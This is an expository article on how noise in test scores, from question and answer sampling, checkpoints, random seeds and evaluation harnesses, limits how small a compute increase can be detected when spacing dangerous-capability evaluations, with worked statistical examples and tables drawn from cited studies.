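# How evaluation noise and run-to-run variation limit predictions of AI capability from training compute

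## Training compute, capability tests and the question of precision

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers who used more compute have generally produced more capable models, and some have relied on this pattern to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or help build weapons. They test again each time compute has grown by a fixed factor. This practice assumes that a known increase in compute adds a roughly known amount of capability. But test scores also vary by chance, which limits how precisely anyone can know that amount.

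### Training runs, seeds and checkpoints

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training begins with random parameters. The training program works through a large body of text in batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run.

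The compute of a training run is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used this approximation, which omits a usually negligible term that grows with context length. A model with one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Three of them would finish the run in a little over a week at that speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, about 17,000 times as many. Because compute has grown so fast (about fourfold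 a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler), ratios are more useful than totals. A compute increment is the factor by which compute grows from one model to another. It is conveniently counted in doublings, so a fourfold increment is two doublings.

A training program uses a random number generator to set a model's starting parameters and, usually, the order of the training text. The number that starts the generator is called the random seed. Repeating a run with the same recipe, text and compute but a different seed produces a different model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied these random choices across twenty models of one billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their starting parameters, and the other ten only in the order of the data.

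Engineers also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run. Each test measures one checkpoint, and neighbouring checkpoints can score differently. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Heineman and colleagues found that scores for models of this size spanned 1.7 percentage points within the last thirty checkpoints of training.

### Loss and test scores

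There are two common ways to measure how good a language model is, and they behave quite differently as compute grows.

Loss is the average penalty for a model's predictions, so lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter, 0.69 if it was one half, and zero if the model was certain and right. Researchers compute the average on text that they kept out of training, called held-out text.

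A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss (or sometimes a test score) to the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. The most widely used form for loss, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) set out in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is, with the letters changed to match those above:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. If a developer splits a given amount of compute optimally between N and D, the loss above E falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). If α = β = 0.3, for example, the exponent is 0.15, and every doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining excess, about a tenth. This regularity makes compute attractive as a measure, but it holds only for well-tuned runs. In small models, Lourie and colleagues could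 not see the curve clearly until they had tried 64 combinations of training settings at each scale.

In the simplest case, a test score is the share of tasks that a model passes. A model that solves 90 of 200 programming tasks scores 45%. This is closer to what people care about than the loss, because harm depends on what a model can do rather than on its average penalty on held-out text. But the score is also less precise, because a test may have a few hundred tasks or fewer, each marked pass or fail, while the loss averages graded penalties over a great many tokens.

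Schaeffer and colleagues identified a further cause in multiple-choice tests. To pass a question, a model must give the correct option a higher probability than each wrong one. Suppose that more compute raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 3% and that of one wrong option from 1% to 4%. The loss on the correct answer improves, but the model now fails a question it used to pass. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve tests and calculated, for each question, the correlation between compute and the result across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the measure was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probability to count only the options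 on offer, and it fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong.

Researchers disagree about how badly this damages prediction. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), averages over many domains follow smooth curves, but individual tasks may improve steadily, level off or get worse as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite their group's earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. By contrast, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted test accuracy fairly well with a simple curve fitted directly from compute. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, the average error over twelve tests was 2 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on the most predictable test, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on a set of school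 mathematics problems.

That success makes it hard to claim that test scores are unpredictable in general. Whether an error of two points is small enough depends on how many points the extra compute adds, which for some tests is not many more than two. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above random guessing, because such scores varied too much. A test for a dangerous capability is most useful as an early warning when scores are roughly in that range, while models still fail nearly all of it.

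### Effective compute

Raw compute doesn't account for better training methods and data, which can let a developer get a stronger model from the same number of operations. Effective compute adjusts for this, so that models trained by different methods can be compared on one scale. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early version of the idea, based on how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018. It estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million times over those years, a factor of 300,000 from raw compute multiplied by a factor of 25 from better algorithms.

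Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, defines effective compute more exactly. A K-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. In practice, a developer could train a series of models with the old method, plot their loss against compute, and find the compute at which that curve reaches the new model's loss. If a new model took 10²⁵ operations to train but its loss matches the old curve at 4 × 10²⁵, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

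Effective compute is itself hard to measure, and Anthropic called its measurement an open research question. The result depends partly on the measure chosen. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute measured by loss grows smoothly but is little better than raw compute as an indicator of risk, whereas effective compute measured by capability tests is more closely related to risk but as irregular as the tests. The efficiency gain from new methods may also change with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at reaching an easy target for the loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. A single multiplier for better methods would therefore be wrong for at least one of these targets. Effective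 compute calculated right after the main training run also leaves out the gains from later work such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), which Heim and Koessler estimate to be equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute in the best cases.

### Why space tests by compute

Developers cannot test a model continuously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) explained that serious tests take a long time and may require fine-tuning first, and that models are hard to evaluate in the middle of a run. A model might therefore cross a danger threshold between two tests without anyone noticing. To limit this risk, developers can schedule tests by compute, which they know before a run starts and can count as it proceeds. If each increment of compute adds a bounded, predictable amount of capability, testing at every increment rules out a large untested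 jump. Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase, with warning thresholds intended to sit some way below the level of real concern.

In a hypothetical example, the danger line is a score of 50% on some test, the developer sets a warning line at 38%, and a fourfold increase in compute between tests never adds more than 10 points. A model that scores 37% is allowed to continue training and can reach at most 47% by the next test, which is above the warning line but still below the danger line. If the same increase can sometimes add 15 points, the model could reach 52%, and the developer would discover the danger only after the model had crossed the line. The model could also cross it with a gain of only 10 points if the test is inexact. If its true level was 41% when it scored 37%, it could reach 51%.

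The approach therefore works only if the gain from an increment of compute can be known to within the margin between the warning and the danger. This is not obviously possible, and Anthropic itself had doubts about it. In an October 2024 note in the version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reported that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. The company has since rewritten the policy.

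### Three questions with different error bars

People use the same test scores to answer three questions, and a margin of error that is right for one can be far too small for another.

The question of how capable a model is concerns one existing set of parameters. The model's test score may be off because the test contains only some of the possible tasks, or because the model answers the same task differently on different attempts. Using more tasks and more attempts reduces both errors.

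A developer may want to know how much more capable a new model is than the last one. The difference between their scores includes the measurement errors of both, though these partly cancel if both models take the same test. Those errors are the only uncertainty that matters if the developer just wants to know which of these two models is stronger, and by how much. If the developer also attributes the difference to compute, run-to-run variation matters too, because the models differ in their random seeds as well as their compute.

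Predicting how much an increment of this size will add in the next run means predicting how a model that does not exist yet will perform. That run will have its own random seed, and no amount of testing on existing models can show how that seed will affect the result.

For example, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three ordinary training runs of a three-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, spanned 1.6 points. Suppose the scores were 80.0, 80.8 and 81.6, and the test measured each model perfectly. The owner of the first model would then know that its capability is 80.0. It doesn't matter to the owner that another seed would have produced a better model, because people will use this one.

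Suppose that doubling compute adds exactly one point on average, and that the larger runs are spread out in the same way, from 81.0 to 82.6. A developer who started from the weakest small model will see a gain of 1.0 to 2.6 points, while one who started from the strongest will see anything from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.0. Without further runs, the two could reach opposite conclusions about the effect of doubling compute, even though the average effect is the same for both and the measurements contain no error.

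The experiment itself, which was designed to measure the benefit of a first phase of training on synthetic data, showed similar variation. The apparent effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. The effect was steadier on the tasks the paper classes as downstream, where every category showed the same direction of effect in all three seeds. On verbatim retrieval, which tests whether a model can reproduce text word for word, the first phase helped in two seeds and did slight harm in the third. Three seeds are very few, but the results suggest that the amount of variation between seeds differs considerably from one test to another.

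In some cases, whether a capability appears at all can depend on the random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scores on some tasks fall into two clusters across seeds, so one seed can show smooth improvement with scale and another a sudden breakthrough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which models of one size either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, and the chance of success rises with size. Its experiments used ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, so the largest models may not behave the same way. Where this pattern holds, adding compute changes the probability that a model gains a capability, and a forecast in percentage points describes an average across runs that may not be close to any single run's score.

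Statistical methods exist for the prediction question. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a set of repeated training runs of the language model BERT, proposes a procedure for comparing training methods that accounts for randomness from both the seeds and the finite test set. The procedure needs several runs of the same kind, and each run takes a lot of compute. Even at three billion parameters, most results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* come from a single run per configuration because compute was limited.

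## From score noise to the smallest detectable compute increment

A test's compute resolution is the smallest increase in compute whose effect on scores a tester can distinguish from chance. Two quantities determine it. The first is the standard error of the difference between two models' scores, which is the typical distance between the observed difference and the one that unlimited measurement would give. The second is the slope, the number of percentage points the score rises when effective compute doubles.

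### Converting points into doublings

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a larger model is better than a smaller one. Even if the two are equally capable, their scores will usually differ a little. The tester therefore counts a difference as real only if it exceeds a chosen threshold. The error in an average over many questions approximately follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), so the scores of two equally capable models will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, about 5% of the time. A threshold of 1.96 standard errors thus gives a false alarm rate of 5%, which statisticians call the significance level.

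A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors is still too small to detect reliably. Chance would push the observed difference below the threshold half of the time, and the tester would miss a real improvement in half of all attempts. To catch the improvement in 80% of attempts, the true difference must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. This 80% is the power of the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adds the two parts to obtain the minimum detectable effect δ:

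δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

The score difference needed to detect a real gap reliably is larger than the threshold for statistical significance. HumanEval, a test of programming ability, has 164 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that two models scoring about 50% on it must differ by 11 points to reach 5% significance, if the tester treats their results as separate samples. Requiring 80% power as well raises the figure to between 15 and 16 points.

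The last step is to divide by the slope. If the score rises b points per doubling, then k doublings add bk points. Setting bk equal to δ gives the resolution in doublings:

k = 2.8 × SE / b

The smallest detectable increase in compute is a factor of 2 to the power k. Because k is an exponent, modest changes in the standard error make large differences to this factor. Halving the standard error replaces the factor with its square root, so if the smallest detectable increase was 64-fold, it becomes eightfold.

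The multiplier of 2.8 assumes conventional error rates, which may not suit a developer testing for dangerous capabilities. At those rates, the test misses a real improvement in one attempt out of five, which is a lot for a test meant to raise an alarm. Raising the power to 95% increases the multiplier to 3.6 and makes every smallest detectable compute increment calculated below 29% larger, measured in doublings.

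### What the standard error contains

The variance of an error is the square of its standard error, and the variances of independent errors add up. For a comparison of two models, A and B, with one training run and one checkpoint of each, the variance of the score difference is

SE² = ω²/n + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(nK) + 2c² + 2s²

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times each model answers each question. The four terms are, in order, question noise, answer noise, checkpoint noise and seed variance. Miller derives the first two. The last two add the sources of variation that Heineman and colleagues studied by repeating training runs, under the simplifying assumption that both models have the same spread.

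The quantity ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. It is smaller when both models answer the same questions, since a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The quantities σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer from each model. The standard deviation of the score is c between neighbouring checkpoints and s between runs that differ only in their random seeds.

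Adding questions reduces the first two terms, because both contain n. Collecting more answers to the same questions reduces only the answer noise. Neither affects c or s. A tester can reduce the checkpoint term by averaging the scores of several checkpoints, as long as their fluctuations are reasonably independent. But the seed term shrinks only if the developer trains more models. With r runs of each size it becomes 2s²/r, so halving its contribution to the standard error takes four runs at each size and four times the training compute. A developer who can do only one run at full scale has to accept the seed term as it is.

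Testers can leave out c and s when they are only choosing between two finished models, but not when they want to attribute the difference to compute.

Wang points out that repeating a test on the same questions can never reveal question noise. Neither can repeating the training run and giving every run the same test. The spread between the runs' scores includes seed variance, answer noise and checkpoint noise, since each run's last checkpoint may happen to be slightly good or bad. Adding this spread to separate estimates of answer and checkpoint noise would therefore count some of the variation twice.

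### A worked example

This illustrative calculation assumes a slope of 5 points per doubling of compute, scores near 50%, pass-or-fail tasks, one attempt per task, and a separate random sample of tasks for each model. A single pass-or-fail result at 50% has a variance of 0.25, which includes both question noise and answer noise. With 40 tasks, the standard error of one model's score is √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times that, or 11.2 points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable difference of 31 points, which at 5 points per doubling equals 6.3 doublings of compute.

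| Test | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable effect | Doublings | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks | 11.2 points | 31 points | 6.3 | 77x |
| 160 tasks | 5.6 points | 16 points | 3.1 | 8.8x |
| 1,000 tasks | 2.2 points | 6.3 points | 1.3 | 2.4x |
| 1,000 tasks, seed standard deviation of 1 point | 2.6 points | 7.4 points | 1.5 | 2.8x |
| Unlimited tasks, seed standard deviation of 1 point | 1.4 points | 4.0 points | 0.8 | 1.7x |

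The 40-task result is approximate, because a gain of 31 points would take a model from, say, 35% to 66%, and few real tests have a constant slope over such a range. But the test is clearly too small to reliably detect compute increments of the size developers have used. A fourfold increase in compute adds 10 points in this example, and the tester would detect it in only about 15% of comparisons. In about one comparison in five, the larger model would score no higher than the smaller one.

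With 1,000 tasks, the tester would detect the same fourfold increase about 99% of the time, but a doubling only about 61% of the time.

The last two rows assume a seed standard deviation of 1 point, though the measured spread varies a good deal between tests. This makes little difference at 1,000 tasks, where the sampling of tasks and answers is still the larger source of error, but it matters more as the test grows. Seed variation alone limits the resolution to 1.7x however many tasks the tester adds, or to about 3x if the seed standard deviation is 2 points. Checkpoint noise, which the table leaves out, would raise these limits further.

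### Why the slope matters as much as the noise

The resolution depends on the ratio of SE to b, so halving the slope worsens it as much as doubling the standard error. If the slope in the example were 2.5 points, a test with 1,000 tasks would have a resolution of 5.7x instead of 2.4x, and the tester would need 4,000 tasks to compensate. The limit set by the seed term would rise from 1.7x to 3x, and adding tasks would not lower it.

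The slope is not constant for a given test. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so as compute grows they tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted is convenient for working out the consequences. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, it is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute, Q is the share of questions the model passes, and A and α are constants that differ from test to test. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that random guessing counts as zero. Differentiating the curve gives the slope:

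b = 100 × ln 2 × α × Q × ln(1/Q) points per doubling

On multiple-choice tests, the rescaling reduces b in proportion to the range between guessing and a perfect score. The product Q × ln(1/Q) is zero at both ends of the scale and peaks at Q = 37%.

Chance variation in pass-or-fail results also shrinks near the ends of the scale, which partly compensates for the flatter slope. The score of a model that passes 99% of questions can't vary much from one sample of questions to the next. But the noise shrinks more slowly than the slope does. If the failure rate drops from 4% to 1%, the standard error from sampling questions and answers falls by about half, while the slope falls by about three quarters. The smallest detectable compute increase, measured in doublings, is therefore about twice as large, and it keeps growing as the test saturates.

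Resolution declines more gradually near 0% than near 100%. If the only noise comes from sampling questions and answers, the formula gives almost the same resolution at a score of 5% as at 50%. This requires enough tasks that a 5% score reflects more than one or two lucky passes, and below that level the resolution collapses. Multiple-choice tests have worse resolution at the low end because a model that knows nothing still passes some questions by luck, so the noise stays large while the slope goes to zero.

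Krajewski and colleagues do not list slopes, but their fitted constants imply them. The table below gives the slopes for a model trained with 10²² operations, and the resolution each test would have with 1,000 independent questions, one answer per question, no pairing, and no seed or checkpoint noise. The headings in the paper's table of constants do not match its printed equation, so the values here are approximate. They assume that the first column is e^(−α) and the second is ln A, which roughly reproduces the accuracies implied by the paper's reported errors.

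| Test | Score at 10²² operations | Points per doubling | Resolution with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 9.2 | 1.6x |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 39% | 5.3 | 2.3x |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34% | 4.5 | 2.5x |
| ARC Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 49% | 3.7 | 3.2x |
| LBPP (harder programming) | 9% | 2.0 | 3.2x |
| SciQ (easier science, multiple choice) | 94% | 1.1 | 8.7x |

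The assumed slope of 5 points therefore looks reasonable for a test in the middle of its range, though the slopes for HumanEval and ARC Challenge are somewhat lower. Although SciQ has the least noise of the six tests because its scores are close to 100%, it has by far the worst resolution. Resolution also worsens near the guessing level. On the same fitted curve for ARC Challenge, a model that scores only two points above that level would need about 11 times as much compute for a detectable improvement, compared with 3.2 times for a model near 49%.

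Actual tests also differ in size. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the smallest detectable compute increase at this point on the curve is about 10x rather than 2.5x.

These slopes come from models with at most 17 billion parameters, all trained with one recipe, so applying them to the largest current models would be a guess. They also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained another series of models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on the programming and mathematics tests stayed at chance. Those models used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, within the range where the original data mixture had produced clear gains. The slope for these tests was effectively zero, so more careful measurement would not have found a benefit from the extra compute.

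*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a far lower estimate of how much scores rise with compute. It fits a curve to the scores of published models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On the flattening part of that curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 points, or 0.3 to 0.6 points per doubling, which is about a tenth of the slope in the worked example. Even if a tester could detect a 2-point difference, it would correspond to a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute.

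The figure of 1 to 2 points can only describe a limited stretch of the curve, because under the paper's formula the gain falls by a factor of about 3.6 with each further tenfold increase in compute. The fit levels off near 95%, and the models around that level differ in design and data as well as compute, so the slope does not describe what would happen if one developer scaled up one recipe. The figure is still a fair illustration of how saturation makes a once quite informative test less informative.

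### Errors that repetition does not remove

All four terms in the variance sum describe errors that change when someone repeats the relevant step by drawing new questions, sampling new answers, saving another checkpoint or training another model. These errors average out over many repetitions. A systematic error does not average out, because it is the same each time. If a test understates a model's ability by 20 points, a million tasks will give a very precise value that is 20 points too low. The expected squared error is SE² plus the square of the systematic error, and more testing reduces only the SE² part.

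The harness, meaning the software around a model during a test, is a common source of such errors. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a series of reasoning tests, published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This test is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model must work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. At 5 points per doubling of compute, a gap of 37 points would correspond to about 170 times more compute.

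The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can carry forward between requests. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to save. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. At the maximum setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The gap is therefore not explained by the fact that the two best scores came from different effort settings.

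This would be hard to attribute to chance, because the Provider Adapter scored at least 36 points higher at all six effort settings ARC Prize tested. The gap also varied widely between settings. At the low setting it was about 80 points, with 17.5% for Standard and 98.0% for the Provider Adapter. A tester therefore could not correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points to every Standard score, even for this one model.

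Neither score is wrong, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is an error. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, immediately compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the difference is 55 points, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37 points of the reported 92-point difference came from the change of harness.

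OpenAI had already raised the problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own harness, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's own later tests of Astra also showed a large effect from the same kind of change.

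If both models in a comparison use the same harness, some of the systematic error may cancel. It cancels completely only if the harness lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is unlikely when one of them is better at using memory or tools. If a developer improves the harness between two assessments, the new score reflects both more compute and better software. Running the older model again with the new harness separates the two effects, and requires one more test but no further training.

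Some of these choices can also become part of the random error if the tester deliberately varies them. Wang lists prompt formatting and answer extraction methods as possible sources of prediction noise, his term for answer noise. A tester who tries ten prompt formats can measure how much the score varies between them and include that spread in the standard error. If the tester uses only one format, the choice still affects every score, but the error bar doesn't include its effect.

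## Noise from the questions asked and the answers sampled

The best way to divide a testing budget between new questions and repeated answers to the same ones depends on the relative sizes of question noise and answer noise. These relative sizes are quite different when scoring one model than when comparing two.

### The error in one model's score

Miller treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, imagined population of similar questions. The model's average over that population is the skill that the test is supposed to measure. The model's score on question i is

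s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the average score the model would get on that question over unlimited attempts, and ε_i is the luck of one attempt. If a model solves a programming task in 70% of attempts, x_i is 0.7, and ε_i is +0.3 when the model passes and −0.7 when it fails.

The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, splits the variance of a score in the same way:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ_i²]

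Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and E[σ_i²] is the variance from randomness in the model's answers, averaged over questions. Dividing the sum of these two terms by the number of questions n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the test score. For pass-or-fail questions answered once each, this simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score, although very small tests need exact intervals instead.

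Miller illustrates the split with a test where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 1. The variance between questions, Var(x), is then 1/12 and the luck variance is 1/6, so luck makes up two thirds of the total. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and six by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled, because the differences between questions remain.

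When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and without reasoning first, the tester can read off the probability that the model gives to the correct option. That probability is x_i, so there is no answer noise. This doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning or works through a long task.

The shares of variance that come from the questions and from the sampled answers differ between tests. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 tasks. The agent passed 15 tasks in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in only some runs. These results imply that answer noise makes up nearly two thirds of the variance of a single attempt, and alone gives one run of the test a standard error of about 6 points. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation,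 and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to the questions. In that study, asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of model calls first on new questions and then on new wordings of the prompt.

If new questions cost nothing to write, asking them is always at least as good as repeating old ones. Answer noise depends only on the total number of answers, so it is the same for 300 questions asked once as for 100 asked three times, but question noise is √3 times larger with the 100 questions. Repeating questions makes sense when the tester has run out of new ones, which happens quickly with long tasks that are expensive to write.

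### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but on many tests they are not. DROP, a reading test, has about 16 questions on each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between scores within a group. Using results from Anthropic's models, he found that the correction made a large difference on two of three tests.

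| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05x | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88x | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10x | about 2,900 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the increase. Almost 90% of the questions in DROP therefore add nothing to the precision of the score.

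*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies a formula from survey sampling to tests of language models. If questions come in groups of m, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions, where ρ is the correlation between two questions in the same group. SWE-bench, in which a coding agent fixes real problems in public software, takes all its tasks from 12 projects. Its human-checked version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. If these were spread evenly over the 12 projects, a correlation of only 0.05 would triple the variance, and the 500 tasks would give about as much precision as 165 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of tasks from the same 12 projects would give no more precision than 240 independent ones.

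A reworded question is not independent of the original. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes tests with several paraphrases of each question, and it treats each question's paraphrases as one unit when estimating error. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

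In a paired comparison, the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error from these differences. The question noise then depends on

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

The last term is the reduction from giving both models the same questions. If the questions come in groups, the tester should apply the clustering correction to the differences between the two models' scores, which may be more or less correlated within a group than the scores themselves.

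Solving Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect for n gives the number of questions that a test needs to detect a true difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Miller's first example has no answer noise and an ω² of 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. His second example has 198 questions and an answer-noise variance of 1/6 for each model. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

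These examples contain an error. Miller derives ω² = 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' question averages, but that correlation gives 1/12, and 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. With 1/12, the first example needs about 727 questions, and the detectable effect in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points when more answers are sampled per question. The general advice still holds, but the required number of questions depends on how similar the two models are, which a tester has to estimate from earlier results.

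Wang measured this similarity on real tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. For models with fairly close scores, the variance of a paired difference on one question is about p(1 − p), where p is either model's score. An unpaired comparison has twice that variance. On most tests, a tester can therefore estimate the standard error of a paired difference as √(p(1 − p)/n) without results for individual questions. For the 40-task test in the earlier example, pairing would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 31 points to 22.

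Wang explains this rule with a simple assumption about question difficulty. Both models have the same chance of passing any given question, and that chance varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which concentrates the chances near 0 and 1. Half of each model's variance then comes from differences between questions and half from randomness in its sampled answers. Comparing the models on the same questions cancels the first half and leaves the second half from both models, which adds up to p(1 − p).

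Some question noise remains after pairing, but Wang found that answer noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, and question noise was typically less than half as large as answer noise. On SWE-bench Verified, he compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, and question noise was only about a sixth as large as answer noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the standard error of that comparison to about a quarter of its value with one answer per question.

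These results are compatible with Messing's finding for MMLU. He studied the error in a single model's accuracy, which includes the full effect of differences in question difficulty, while Wang's paired comparisons cancel most of that effect.

Wang found that pairing and averaging together made a large difference on HumanEval for models scoring about 50%. The last column of this table applies an 80% power requirement to his figures.

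| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for 5% significance | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points | 15–16 points |
| Unpaired, many answers | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

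If scores rise 5 points per doubling of compute and there is no other noise, the smallest compute increase that the best of these methods could detect is 1.5x to 2.2x, compared with almost 9x for the worst.

Wang's rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests, the score differences between models that score close to random guessing are noisier, because the models' lucky guesses are independent of each other. Wang also used only tests of correctness and did not correct for groups of related questions, so the rule may understate the error on a test like SWE-bench.

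Pairing also requires both models to face exactly the same task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, rejected one of her planned comparisons because one system would have received a modified copy of the software while the other received the original. Although the tasks had the same names, subtracting one system's scores from the other's would not have cancelled out task difficulty. Differences in time limits, tool permissions or grading cause the same problem.

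### Agents that take many steps

Answer noise matters especially for agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token). Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

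All ten runs used the same tasks, so this spread includes answer noise but no question noise. One combination had an average score of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a single run at that score, √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Answer noise therefore accounts for about half of the variance, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest.

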